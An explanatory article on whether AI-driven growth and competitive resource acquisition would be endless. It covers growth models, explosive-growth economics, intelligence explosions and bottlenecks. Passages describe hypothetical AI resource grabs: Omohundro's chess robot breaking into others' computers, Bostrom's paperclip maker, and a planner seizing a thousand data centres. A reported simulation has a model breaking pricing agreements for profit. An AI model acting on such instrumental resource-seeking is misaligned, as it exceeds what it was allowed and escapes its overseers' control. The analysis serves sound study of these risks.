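# Whether AI-driven growth would go on without limit, and whether competition pushes AI systems to use ever more resources

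## What the claim says

Some writers on the long-term future argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would cause expansion with no natural end. They reason that better decisions and more resources give an actor an advantage over rivals that hold back, so every actor that keeps competing keeps expanding. The argument draws on economics, evolutionary theory and physics, and it treats as one three questions that may have different answers: whether AI can make growth much faster, whether competition forces each actor to use more resources, and whether either would continue for ever.

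Suppose two parcel-delivery firms, North and South, are each managed by an AI system and each have half of a market. North invests its profit in more computing power. Its AI then forecasts demand a little better and plans shorter routes, so North can charge less, win some of South's customers, and invest a larger profit in computing the next year. South can either match the spending or lose market share. If it matches, neither firm gains on the other, but both run more machines than before. Either could still pull ahead by buying more, so nothing in the example gives them a reason to stop.

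AI-run firms already exist, but they are small and clumsy. In late 2026 Andon Labs, a research group that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, had three leading models start five real online businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes one of the busier businesses, which offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Spending little worked best in this trial because extra spending brought in almost nothing. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a simulation in which restraint was less profitable. Three models ran competing vending machines for a virtual year and agreed to charge at least $2.15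 a drink, but one immediately charged $2.14. The model that broke the most agreements, 11, finished with the most money. Neither trial measured whether competition increases resource use, which is what the claim is about.

### Kinds of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a given time, usually a year. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so that the doubling time stays the same. Small differences in the rate matter enormously after a few decades:

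| Growth rate | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.3 times the start | 4.4 times |
| 15% a year | 5 years | 4 times | about 1,080 times |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 498,000 times |

Each of the three rates roughly matches one in the debate. The world economy usually grows at about 3% a year, and economists call growth explosive when it reaches about 30%. The middle row is close to the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that rate at about 15% a year over the last five years, although the series it plots covers data centres in general. The paper also reports that world energy use grew at an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024.

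Super-exponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, such as 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starts from the equation that economists commonly use for such processes, dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and k is a constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. In this equation, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, but other kinds of growth can have a rising rate without one. If the 10-20-30 pattern continues, for example, the rate rises forever but A is still finite at every date.

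Logistic growth starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling and the second term increasingly slows growth as A rises. Suppose k is 15% a year and the quantity starts at 1% of its ceiling. After 16 years it has grown tenfold, but its growth rate has fallen only from 14.9% to 13.5%. Another 15 years bring it to half the ceiling, with the rate down to 7.5%, and the curve then flattens quickly. Anyone who measured only the first 16 years would have reported steady exponential growth. Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve like this one, and that super-exponential growth could level off too. Past growth figures alone therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists, even if growth has been long and steep.

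### What is supposed to grow

In this debate, "growth" can mean a rise in economic output (the money value of goods and services), energy and material use, compute (computing power, measured in operations or in the chips and electricity used to perform them), or one actor's share of any of these. These often rise together, so it is easy to switch from one to another mid-argument, but each can rise while another stays flat.

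Output can rise without more energy or materials. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, suggests that trade in online services could keep gross domestic product rising while the physical flow through the economy stays level. Energy use can also rise without more output, as when a mine digs deeper for poorer ore and burns more fuel to produce the same amount of metal. Compute can rise without using more electricity if each new generation of chips performs more operations per unit of electricity. It can also rise without increasing output, as when North and South both double their computing but deliver the same parcels as before.

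Shares behave differently again, because all the shares in a market must sum to 100%. North can grow at South's expense in a market that does not grow. An actor can also keep everything it owns and still lose share. If it holds 10 units out of 100 and everyone else's 90 units become 990, its share falls from 10% to 1%. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes these two senses of being "outcompeted". A type of agent may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep them but become an ever smaller part of the whole. In the second case, an actor content with its 10 units has no pressing reason to compete for more, provided its property is safe. Bostrom doubts that it would be safe for long against much more powerful competitors, and much of the argument depends on that doubt.

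### Three meanings of "endless"

In its weakest sense, "endless" means longer than anyone can plan for. A power company with a 30-year horizon may treat 15% annual growth as endless if it sees no limit within that time, although 30 years at that rate is only about six doublings. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) frames the question for the AI industry as how many doublings the technology can go through before it meets a limit. The possible limits it names are mundane: too little power and water, a turn in the financial markets, and disappointment with the products.

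A stronger claim is that growth continues until physical limits stop it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long that would take if the world's energy use grew exponentially from its present 633 exajoules a year. The time to reach any fixed limit on yearly use is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use, divided by the growth rate. At 1% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 1,000 years, and demand would equal the entire output of the Sun in about 3,000. At 3% the figures are roughly 330 and 1,000 years, at 10% they are 100 and 300, and at 15% they are 67 and 200. The 15% figures need caution because they apply AI's growth rate to all of the world's energy use. AI accounted for about 1.5% of electricity in 2024, and at 15% a year it would take about four decades to match today's total energy use. A more reliable result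 is that doubling the limit adds only one doubling time, which is 70 years at 1% and less than five at 15%.

The claim can also mean growth literally without bound, in which the quantity eventually passes every finite size. Hardly anyone defends this for physical things. Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field expects a real singularity; they expect their model to stop fitting first. But some measures can harmlessly become infinite. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%.

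Growth without limit can be slow. In an infinite universe with evenly scattered stars, a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources for ever. But the volume it could reach would grow as the cube of the time since it set out, so its yearly growth rate would be 3 divided by the number of years elapsed. That is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a millennium and 0.0003% after a million years. Populations that can copy themselves can grow exponentially, so Bostrom concludes that no speed of expansion physics allows would let their resources keep pace.

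### The argument in six steps

With these distinctions in hand, the argument comes to this:

1. AI turns resources into labour and better decisions. With more chips and electricity, an actor can run more AI workers or give each decision more thought.
2. Both give an advantage over rivals.
3. Rivals who hold back lose ground.
4. So each surviving actor keeps expanding.
5. So the total expands.
6. This has no end.

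Different parts of the claim come from different authors. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that if nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, whoever keeps up the highest average speed will come to own the frontier of space settlement. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* makes a similar argument about economics, that competition among colonists should favour the highest feasible rate of growth. Bostrom argues that unchecked competition would be won by agents that put everything into their own proliferation and nothing into leisure or enjoyment, and that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this.

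In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect steps 1 and 2 from AI systems in particular. He argued that, whatever their goals, they will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless their designers counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that competition strengthens this tendency, because rivals profit from an agent's irrational choices and so push it to make better ones. Pueyo applied the selection argument to markets, using a thought experiment in which the fastest-growing AI-run firms crowd out the rest, whether or not any human benefits. The most recent version, from 2025, adds agents with locust-like values, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and so have no later goal to save resources for.

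Step 4 is ambiguous about what expands. An actor can keep up with its rivals by acquiring more resources or by getting more out of those it has. Omohundro's later essay *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) treats efficiency as a drive separate from acquisition, attractive because an improvement has to be made only once but benefits the system for as long as it runs. South might respond to North with a better routing algorithm and no extra chips. Whether efficiency replaces expansion or leads to more of it is an empirical question, and the answer has varied by industry.

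Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. Suppose eight firms of equal size share a market that never grows. In each round, half of them fail and the survivors take over their customers, until one firm is left and competition ends. Every survivor has doubled in size in each round, as in step 4, but the total has stayed the same. The total rises only if the actors' gains exceed the losses they inflict on one another, so at least some of the growth must come from something no rival already holds, such as idle land, uncaptured sunlight or a better technique. Pueyo assumes that selection makes every firm maximise its growth, but still finds it unclear whether this would maximise the growth of the whole economy, since firms depend on one another for demand. Open conflict could even shrink the total. Bostrom lists spending on arms and protection, damage, and lost chances to collaborate among the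 drawbacks of a general struggle for resources.

Getting from step 5 to step 6 requires a further argument about limits. A total that has expanded for a century may be on the early part of a logistic curve. Ord distinguishes between a ceiling on the level, which stops growth, and a limit on the growth rate, which stops only the acceleration. In the second case, growth continues exponentially at a steady rate, and may do so for a long time before it reaches a ceiling of its own. Rivals might also agree to stop, or a singleton might make them.

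Selection itself may not always favour expansion. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth, and that only those that replace material growth with other goals will survive the crisis. Like Hanson, Papagiannis was arguing from natural selection, which he expected to fill the galaxy with stable and "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson regarded such forecasts as astronomers' intuitions about society and wanted a formal model instead. His model reaches the opposite result because he assumes that there is always an open frontier, where those who move on fastest escape the limits on those they leave behind.

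## How AI could make growth feed on itself

An economy spends part of its output on machines, and the machines add to its later output. This loop has run for centuries, but limited labour holds it back. A bakery can bake more bread with a second oven, but a tenth is mostly a waste of money unless the bakery hires another baker. If AI turns resources into labour, as step 1 of the argument holds, the owner can also buy the labour to run the extra ovens.

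Economists call an input accumulable if people can produce more of it and stockpile it, as they can with machines. Human labour is not accumulable, because spending more this year does not produce more adult workers next year. AI that could do people's jobs would make labour accumulable, since anyone with enough chips and electricity could run another copy.

Suppose an economy reinvests a quarter of its output, each unit of capital (machines, buildings and computers) yields 1.5 units of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.05, or 32.5% a year. In a textbook model with a fixed number of workers, where labour earns 70% of income, ten times as much capital only doubles output. Each unit of capital then yields 0.3 units, and capital grows by only 2.5% a year. Growth stops when capital reaches about 18 times its starting level, because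 reinvestment then only replaces what wears out. But if AI workers are part of the capital, ten times as much capital gives ten times the output. The yield stays at 1.5, and the economy keeps growing at 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

That growth is exponential, not super-exponential, and its rate depends heavily on how much output each unit of capital yields. In today's rich economies, each unit yields roughly a third of a unit of output a year, and at that yield the same calculation gives growth of only 3.3%. So removing the brake does not produce explosive growth unless AI workers are also cheap relative to what they produce.

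*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how cheap AI workers would have to be for the economy to grow explosively, meaning by more than 30% a year. If technology stands still, the economy saves 20% of its income, and each AI worker does as much as an average American one, then an AI worker must cost $15,000 or less. The paper's estimate of the cost at 2023 chip prices is also $15,000, for AI that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess for the human brain. If the brain's true figure is ten times higher, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

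### The case for explosive growth

Hanson made an early version of the case in 2001. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, output in his model grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and by about 40% a year afterwards, roughly as fast as computers improve.

Tom Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, which most later writers use. Davidson argues that for thousands of years more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again, so growth gradually sped up. This loop ended around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because higher output would fund more of them. Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

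The history also shows that a curve can fit past growth well and still predict future growth badly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population with a curve that became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is growing more slowly than it was in 1960. The curve depended on a link between output and births that had already begun to fail.

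Erdil and Besiroglu also used the 30% threshold, but required output to be 30% above its highest previous level, so that recovery from a disaster would not count. Besides the cheap-worker calculation, they argued from increasing returns. Doubling all the machines and workers should double output with existing technology. It also doubles research effort, which improves the technology, so output more than doubles, even though ideas get harder to find. On the estimates they used for the American economy, growth still accelerates as long as doubling every physical input raises output by about 60% or more.

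They then considered nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth once AI could do nearly all human work. Governments could restrict large training runs or keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, but they would have to do so almost everywhere, for decades, while the profits from breaking the rules grew. England similarly banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

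Automation might also be too slow to make growth explosive. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow by only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the slowest plausible pace was 30 to 40 years. Factories might take too long to build, although China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% for shorter periods. AI might be so unreliable that people have to supervise it in many jobs. Customers might insist on human therapists, teachers or chess players, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that this would apply to more than 5% to 10% of tasks.

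Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can still be substantial. Overall, they concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They did not treat the objections as independent, because AI that could get around one obstacle would probably get around others. They also warned against confidence either way, because every model they used describes economies in which people did the work.

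### When AI improves its own successors

AI could also speed up the research that improves AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute. If A grows according to dA/dt = kAʳ, each doubling of A takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before, so the exponent r determines whether doublings speed up or slow down. Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last if r is 0.5, equally long if r is 1, and 0.7 times as long if r is 1.5. The table starts all three cases at A = 1, with k = 0.3 a year.

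| | After 5 years | After 6.5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 16 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 | 7 | 20 | 403 |
| r = 1.5 | 16 | 1,600 | infinite since year 6.7 | – |

Two opposing effects determine r. Ord derives their combined effect from a research equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If the amount of compute is fixed, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. That multiplies the pace of research by 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. But progress also uses up the easy ideas, an effect Jones measured with β. Together, these give r = 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β.

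Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that λ is about a third of β for technology in the American economy as a whole. If the same were true of AI software, r would be below 1, and automated research on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow down. Growth still accelerates in their model because extra output also buys more machines and more workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of the field. They find that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

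AI software may be different, though. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. If it has, returns to research are strong enough for explosive growth. The test assumes that a million AI researchers working in parallel would contribute as much as the model implies, which the essay's title questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a model with economic feedback, but leaves measuring that model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration to future work.

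Forecasters have had to rely on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, a 65% chance that better chip designs and processes would, and an 80% chance that building more chips would, though this is the slowest and most physical of the three feedback loops.

The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if the two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and just 5% automation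 elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

Most of these models treat a better AI as a larger number of equal workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most successful researchers. Its own model separates efficiency, which adds workers, from capability, which widens the range of research tasks AI can do. If capability stalls, a growing number of AI workers are limited to the same set of tasks.

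AI could greatly accelerate technology even if none of these loops explodes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, its growth rate will largely determine how fast the combined effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, though fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

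### Why acceleration need not lead to a singularity

Modellers do not expect real quantities to become infinite, so if their equations reach a singularity at some date, something the equations leave out must take over before then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that frictions usually slow such growth in finite natural systems long before the singularity. Ord's paper investigates the question in detail.

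Part of Ord's answer is that the singularity comes from the choice of equation. He replaces kAʳ with an arbitrary function f(A). A small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value upwards. If that integral is finite, there is a singularity. With r = 1.5, successive doublings take 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, in units of the first doubling's time, and infinitely many of them add up to only about 3.4. But if f(A) is A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks growth could take this form if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

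More importantly, these equations leave out the delay before an improvement takes effect. In practice, an AI system helps to design a successor, engineers train it, and only then can the successor start on the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the year, even if every round squares it.

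A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time is unlimited and there is no singularity. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them are over within two years. In that case, even small gains per round would be enough. Each round could add one unit to A, or ever smaller amounts, as long as their sum eventually passes every finite level.

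Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computers take two years to double in speed. Once AI does the research, each doubling in computer speed halves the time to the next. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. On this schedule, the eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, including the time to design new chips, refit factories and deliver the products.

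Ord therefore expects generation times to reach a minimum. Replacing today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, so the improvements from that fast loop would soon run out. From this he sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

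The limits of intelligence itself could set the ceiling, but Ord lists others that might apply first, such as gaps in the training data, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or flaws in the AI system that began the process. He doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is, and the minimum generation time is a judgement, not a measurement. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times. Growth data alone would not show whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on the whole future path of returns, not just the part observed so far. A process without a singularity can still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

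### Bottlenecks

The forecasts of explosive growth mostly assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work. If it replaces them in only some tasks, the remaining tasks can limit growth. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other is. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is 1 or more, a large enough supply of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

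Suppose AI can perform tasks that account for 80% of spending, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output Y then follows 1/Y = 0.8/a + 0.2/b, where a and b are the amounts of the automated tasks and the other tasks, and Y, a and b all equal 1 today. If b stays at 1, ten times as much of the automated tasks raises output 3.6-fold, a hundred times as much raises it 4.8-fold, and even an unlimited amount raises it only fivefold. If the automated tasks were only 2% of spending, an unlimited amount of them would raise output by about 2%.

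The fivefold cap depends on b staying fixed. If everyone whose job is automated moves to tasks AI cannot do, and they are equally good at the new work, b also rises fivefold and the cap becomes 25-fold, as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives. Growth can also be explosive before output reaches the cap. If output rose fivefold within six years, it would grow by more than 30% a year on average.

Software development is a useful test of the objection because AI arrived there early and each stage of the work leaves records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone together raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 180%.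 Lines of code increased about seventeenfold, but projects increased by 50% and finished releases by only 30%, so most of the extra code did not result in usable products. In four large app stores, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use, perhaps because the extra apps are poor or because users need time to find them.

These results fit an elasticity of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed to turn it into a product. At that elasticity, unlimited automation of 80% of the work would raise output only 1.7-fold if human effort stayed fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu had considered an elasticity below about a third unrealistically low, because studies of machines and labour across the American economy give 0.45 to 0.87. The 0.25 estimate comes from AI rather than older machines, but it does not overturn the economy-wide estimates because it covers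 only one industry and the study could not observe software that companies write for their own use.

Economists whose models centre on bottlenecks expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that machine productivity in a typical task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth. Yet growth did not take off, because the tasks that people still did held it back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti find output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

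Physical work could remain a bottleneck for especially long. Skills that people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often need far more computing than logic or mathematics, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing per hour as thinking does. With compute growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the thinking tasks after 11.5 years and the physical ones after 92. The order is more believable than the dates. The example starts from 10²² operations a year for all the world's AI chips, but the paper's introduction gives the same number in a unit that normally means operations per second. Starting from the per-second figure, AI would take over the physical tasks within about six years.

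Research also requires physical resources. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists compute for experiments and data for training as possible limits on progress in software. For example, a lab with a million AI researchers but no spare chips could propose far more experiments than it could run.

### Automating the bottlenecks

The main reply is that AI can take over the bottlenecks too. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise at most fivefold when AI does 80% of the work, twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. Moving from 50% to 51% raises this cap by only 2%, while moving from 98% to 99% doubles it. So if automation advanced by one percentage point a year, growth would be modest for decades and then become extremely fast. Erdil and Besiroglu used this pattern to argue that slow automation would delay explosive growth but probably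 not prevent it. A long period of disappointing growth is therefore weak evidence that explosive growth won't follow.

Automating the remaining tasks would also become increasingly profitable, because once the other tasks are cheap, most spending goes to the few that still need people. The software study contains some evidence that AI is taking on more of these tasks. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, whereas the newest agents also bundle changes and submit them for review. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%, and all the tools together raised them by 30%. Each generation of tools has eased the bottleneck, though releases have grown much more slowly than the output of code.

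Both sides accept much of this reasoning. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had removed the vast majority of bottlenecks, but argues that the time needed to reach that point will delay the large gains. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion in their model if automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario, largely because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will learn the last few tasks, and whether people will always keep some for themselves by law or by preference.

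If AI did learn them all, labour would no longer limit growth, but other inputs would. Some, such as land and sunlight, are fixed however much people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so urban land could grow less than a hundredfold. If urban land use grew in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up all the habitable land in about 16 years.

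## What a poor decision costs, and how much computing that justifies

Limits on land and sunlight restrict what a whole economy can produce, but any one firm or AI system may still have reasons to seek more resources. One reason is that mistakes get more expensive as an actor grows. Suppose North, the parcel firm from the earlier example, wastes 1% of its fuel on imperfect routes. With ten vans that each burn $50 of fuel a day, the waste costs $5 a day, too little to justify buying a computer to prevent it. With 10,000 vans it costs $5,000 a day, which would pay for much more route planning. So if better decisions take more computing, an actor that controls more resources should also use more computing.

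That is hard to dispute, but the argument for endless expansion also assumes that the justified spending keeps rising. We can illustrate when it would with a simple model that is not based on data.

### How much thinking is worth paying for

Let S be the stakes, meaning the value of everything a decision affects, and let c be the compute spent on it. Suppose the loss from deciding imperfectly is S × k × c⁻ᵃ. Here k is the share of the stakes lost when the actor uses one unit of compute, and a measures how quickly further compute reduces the loss. If each unit costs p, the actor pays Skc⁻ᵃ + pc in total. More compute shrinks the first term and raises the second, so the total is lowest when the last unit saves exactly what it costs. That happens when akS × c⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃ⁾ = p, which gives

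c = (akS/p)^(1/(1+a)).

The best amount of compute therefore grows as S to the power 1/(1+a). The table uses a = 0.5, k = 10% and a price of $50 a unit.

| Stakes | Best amount of compute | Spending on compute | Remaining loss | Spending as a share of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 units | $5,000 | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 10,000 units | $500,000 | $1 million | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | 1 million units | $50 million | $100 million | 0.005% |

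Stakes 1,000 times larger justify 100 times the compute. In this model, spending on compute can grow without limit, but only if the stakes do, and it becomes a smaller share of the stakes as they grow. This holds for any positive a, because 1/(1+a) is then below 1. A thousandfold rise in stakes justifies about 530 times the compute if compute reduces mistakes only slowly (a = 0.1), but only 10 times the compute if a = 2.

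Better decisions also make the actor richer, which raises the stakes again, but in the model this feedback quickly dies out. An actor with $1 billion at stake loses only 0.1% of it to poor decisions, so perfect decisions would raise the stakes by 0.1%, which would justify about 0.07% more compute. The effect is larger if the decision sets a growth rate. An actor that grows at 2% a year instead of 3% ends up 39% poorer after 50 years, so the stakes of choosing well include everything it could have owned by then. But the stakes still have to keep growing to justify ever more compute.

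The share shrinks only if a larger actor makes larger decisions, not just more of them, and this often isn't the case. If North writes one routing program and copies it to 1,000 depots worth $1 million each, it faces a single billion-dollar decision and should use 10,000 units of compute. If each depot needs its own plan, North should use 100 units on each, or 100,000 in all, and its compute use grows in proportion to its size. Computing can't prevent some losses, such as those from an unforeseeable storm, so these losses don't justify extra compute even though they grow with the stakes.

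In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon developed the theory of bounded rationality, which describes how people make decisions with limited time and mental capacity. He argued that they often "satisfice", or search only until they find an option that is good enough. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to AI programs. They treated each further computation as an action, worth doing only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the drawback of taking longer. The formula above is the same kind of rule for when to stop computing.

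Computing also has to compete with other uses of the same money. Omohundro's essay *rational agents have universal drives* calls this the resource balance principle, which says that a system should move resources between its parts until one more unit would do equal good in each. A parcel firm that already plans its routes very well but has worn-out tyres should spend its money on tyres. The best amount of thinking can also fall over time. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has few decisions left to make, and it digests part of its own brain.

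### Resources as a means to almost any end

The model takes the stakes as given. But if Omohundro is right that AI systems tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, the systems will raise the stakes themselves. Acquiring resources would then be an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals.

Omohundro illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Nothing in its goal rules out breaking into other people's computers. The robot also benefits from getting resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Omohundro expects such systems to search for unclaimed resources, most of which are in space, and to try to reach each new region first.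 He proposes to counter these tendencies with cooperative goals and laws.

The chess robot's goal has no upper limit, because it could always win another game. Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal might not stop at modest resources. An AI whose goals concerned only one planet could still use resources from elsewhere to calculate better ways of running that planet, or to defend it. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32 and that each met the specification.

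Suppose the paperclip maker starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance that something is wrong, and each round of checks and repairs cuts that chance to a tenth. The first round raises its probability of success by 0.09 percentage points, the second by 0.009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, but if each round costs the agent even a billionth of what success is worth to it, it should stop after six rounds. Bostrom says that the acquisition is unlimited only if it has no relevant cost to the agent. In the decision-cost model, this means setting p to zero, which makes the best amount of compute infinite even though the stakes are fixed.

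An agent with a single aim comes close to meeting that condition, because once the paperclips exist it has nothing else to spend resources on. If it also cared about leaving forests standing, each new computer built on forest land would set back that second aim. Bostrom adds that with advanced technology, expansion could require very few resources. For example, an agent could settle much of the reachable universe by building one spacecraft that makes copies of itself.

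Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence without serious rivals. He says competition could change the conclusion in ways nobody yet understands well, for example because others may already hold everything within reach. His argument is therefore clearest where there is no competition, which weakens the hope that a singleton would end expansion. A singleton could hold back everyone else and still have its own reasons to expand.

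### Aims that can be satisfied, and agents that cannot wait

A designer could try to remove the paperclip maker's reason for endless checking by counting its goal as fully met once the chance of success passes 99%. This would make it a satisficer in Simon's sense, and further checks beyond that point would gain it nothing. However, a plan that first seizes a thousand data centres would also pass 99%, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a more modest one. So the goal probably also has to limit the means, for instance by scoring plans lower the more resources they use.

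An urgent goal can also make it pointless to accumulate resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing new technology or collecting resources would only delay the delivery.

Goals that extend further into the future are harder to dismiss, even if the agent values later gains less than earlier ones. Suppose it discounts the future by 5% a year, and a probe uses one unit of resources and returns three units ten years later. Those three units are worth 1.8 at launch, more than the one unit used, so the probe is worth launching. The same would be true of a launch in a million years, because, as Bostrom points out, the delay discounts what the probe uses and what it returns by the same factor. But if the three units took 30 years to arrive, they would be worth only 0.7 at launch, and the probe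 would never be worth launching. Discounting therefore stops expansion when each round takes too long to return more value than it uses, which could matter a good deal for journeys between stars.

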